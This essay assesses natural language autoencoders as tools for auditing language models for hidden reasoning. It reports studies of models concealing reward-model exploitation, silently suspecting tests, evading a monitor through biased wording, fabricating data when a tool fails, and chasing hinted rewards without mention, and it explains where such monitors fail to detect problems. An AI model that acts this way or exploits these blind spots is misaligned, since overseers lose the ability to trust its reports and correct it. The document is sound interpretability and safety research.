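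How reliable a method for reading a model's unspoken reasoning must be depends on what auditors use it for. To produce leads for an investigator, it only has to be right fairly often, provided that someone can check the leads. To detect a problem at a known error rate, auditors also need to know how often the method misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms. To certify that no problem exists, they need a method thorough enough that finding nothing is strong evidence of no problem.

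### From activations to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 and has used in several audits. It is one of the tools the company's interpretability team now favours for translating activations into text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer turns activations into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into activations.

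The researchers run ordinary text through the original model and record its activations at one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with instructions to describe these activations, which take the place of one token in the prompt. The verbalizer does not receive the original text. It writes four or five short passages, and the reconstructor uses them to estimate the recorded activations.

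If **h** is the list of activations, *z* is the verbalizer's text and R(*z*) is the reconstruction, the error is

‖**h** − R(*z*)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with smaller errors earning higher rewards. The reconstruction score is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

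An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given activations in place of a token. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a model would be thinking at the end of it. This training alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of these summaries. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising.

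The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for, as they would with a linear probe. It also produces sentences, which don't need further labelling the way an SAE's output does.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Suppose a model has only two possible lists of activations, one when it suspects a test and one when it doesn't. A verbalizer that writes "suspects a test" for the first and "trusts the user" for the second allows perfect reconstruction. So does a verbalizer that swaps the two descriptions, as long as its reconstructor learns the swapped code. Both get a perfect score, even though everything the second verbalizer writes is false, so the score alone can't show whether a description is true.

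The initial summaries start both copies off with the ordinary meanings of words, which makes a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text. But these checks don't test whether the explanations are true, because a false claim stays false when it is reworded or translated.

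Partly false explanations are a more realistic worry. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish between identifying a state and describing what it does. They imagine an explanation that associates a state with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the state. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score, and replacing it with a false claim would lower the score only if the new wording made the reconstruction less accurate.

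A true and informative statement can also earn no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the activations are equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The statement "the direction is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the two that remain average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the statement. The paper proposes a different training signal that can reward such statements. In its experiments, this signal slowed the growth of invented content but didn't remove it.

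The explanations contain plenty of invented content. Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations either had no support in the text the model was reading or contradicted it. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three other names. But the explanations were still informative. A separate model that read only an explanation could pick the original passage's continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true of the model, which can represent things that the passage doesn't mention.

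More training doesn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. They also cite a study in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but gave explanations that differed in plausibility.

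In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded checkable true claims and penalised false ones briefly at the end of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations avoided errors by becoming vague and full of hedges.

Auditors can tell which claims deserve more trust. In the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These results cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning might follow the same pattern, but nobody has shown that they do. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a sensible approach to this problem by judging each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction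 as support for the whole explanation.

### Leads that investigators could check

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

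In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, and found features for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the problem. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

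Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 read a line of verse ending in "grab it", the explanation indicated a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

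A second experiment used a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference to the activations made odd answers more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice, but point out that it doesn't show the state is a belief, since the edit may act like a new instruction. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

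These cases are successes that the method's developers chose to report. The auditing benchmark is a better test because it also counts failures. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An AI agent questioned the trained Haiku model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws.

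Agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without an autoencoder they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the first stage of it, because those agents found the invented documents almost immediately. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a single cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

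Autoencoders can also describe how a retrained model differs from the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied one to the difference between the two models' activations. Each retrained model concealed a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

Some apparent successes may not require access to the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tests of earlier methods, a model could do as well by reading the original input. The same may be true of the five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to show that explanations become more informative during training. Scores rose on all five, though on one the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved only from 83% to 86%. The researchers concede that a model with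 the full input would probably do well.

Bazzani and Mossing addressed this by choosing facts that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, struggled to report, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the essay itself. Its activations therefore seem to contain information that it couldn't report when asked directly.

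The method already meets the standard for leads. A success rate of 15% is useful when the alternative is under 3%, and a wrong lead wastes only the time spent checking it. But auditors need some way to check the leads. As Šekrst and Geld observe, auditors can check a claim about faulty training data by finding the data, but they have no comparable record for a hidden aim or an intention to deceive.

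### Detection at a known error rate

The researchers also tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each token and used another model to check the explanations for references to being tested. If any of the 50 contained one, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time.

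By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of the transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations on Claude.ai was under 1%. On seven of the 16 evaluations, the measure exceeded 5% although the model never wrote down any suspicion.

The 97% is how often the grader interpreted an explanation as a person would, not how often the explanation was true. To check whether the explanations were true, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the model's suspicion. The measure of suspicion rose when they altered the activations to make the model more aware of being tested, and fell when they did the opposite. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

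These checks show that the measure tracks something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld argue that this could be a sense that a prompt is artificial, or recognition of a benchmark's format, rather than a belief about being tested. The difference matters to an auditor because a model could recognise the style of a chemistry exam without behaving any differently.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 tokens sampled from each, and about 10% with 100. The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations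 or conditions.

Without confirmed cases, auditors can't convert such a measure into an error rate, because an accurate detector and an inaccurate one could produce the same flags. Suppose a detector flags 16 of 100 transcripts. If the model suspected a test in exactly those 16, the detector made no mistakes. If the model suspected a test in 40, including only 8 of the 16, the detector missed 32 cases and raised 8 false alarms.

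### The shortage of confirmed deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why confirmed cases are hard to get. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to achieve something by giving someone a false belief. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and the team argues that no adequate collection exists.

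It is difficult to tell whether a model is carrying out a strategy or a learned reflex. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the other applicants in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned to get round the monitor or learned to write that way without representing the monitor at all.

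Role-play also makes deception hard to label. One test tells the model that it is a secret agent with a security breach to hide, and then the president asks it whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but surrounded this false answer with descriptions of its posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. A novelist who invents a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, so it's unclear whether the reply should be labelled deceptive.

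Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning. They think it may have believed the prompt, in which case calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake.

They consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could label examples using a model's written reasoning, but a detector tested only on these examples could miss models that deceive more carefully, as the lie detector in the previous section does. Researchers could train a model to lie, but it might then lie only by reflex. Researchers could also look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes. Agents may provide clearer evidence, since their actions can contradict their claims.

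Some narrower problems do have known answers, so error rates can be measured. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up the missing information without admitting it. Their method looked for signs of this in the autoencoder's explanations, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the transcripts in which the model hadn't made anything up. However, the detection results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare versions of the autoencoder.

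*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaves in a certain way. A claim counts as true if the edit shifts the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifts it by at most 15. Researchers can measure the shift by running the model, so this test also doesn't require knowing the model's intentions. According to Bazzani and Mossing, autoencoders and several other methods that use activations did no better on it than reading the transcript alone.

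Current tools therefore can't detect hidden intentions at a known error rate, most obviously because researchers lack reliable labels. Nobody has shown that researchers can't create these labels, for example by changing a model's situation in many ways and seeing which account of its beliefs predicts what it does. But Smith and colleagues allow that the evidence may sometimes fit several accounts of a model's beliefs equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. In those cases, a detector would have no error rate because there would be no correct answer to check it against.

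### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose auditors think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive. Their audit finds 15% of such motives, as in the best result on the benchmark, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 46%. Twenty independent audits like this would find the motive 96% of the time, but audits that use the same tool miss the same things. For example, autoencoders that read a later layer of the benchmark model described individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

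Auditors can also miss things because an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, which makes it impractical to examine every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over many tokens. This made signs of a fabricated answer easier to detect, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the fabricated passage. But it diluted the signs of a secret word, which were concentrated at one point in the transcript.

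Some information may never appear in an explanation, because a model may be unable to put everything it represents into words. A model could also deceive people without any consistent internal sign of it. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack but may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any component that represents the attack. Cryptographic results also show limits on what any practical inspection of a model can rule out.

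It may therefore be impossible to certify a broad claim such as "this model has no hidden aims". A narrow claim about specified behaviour on a limited set of inputs is more realistic, but auditors would need to test those inputs or prove the claim for them, because an absence of suspicious explanations is weak evidence. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will overlook this weakness. Anthropic's announcement described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and a regulator who takes that literally could treat an audit that finds no incriminating thoughts as proof that the model has none.
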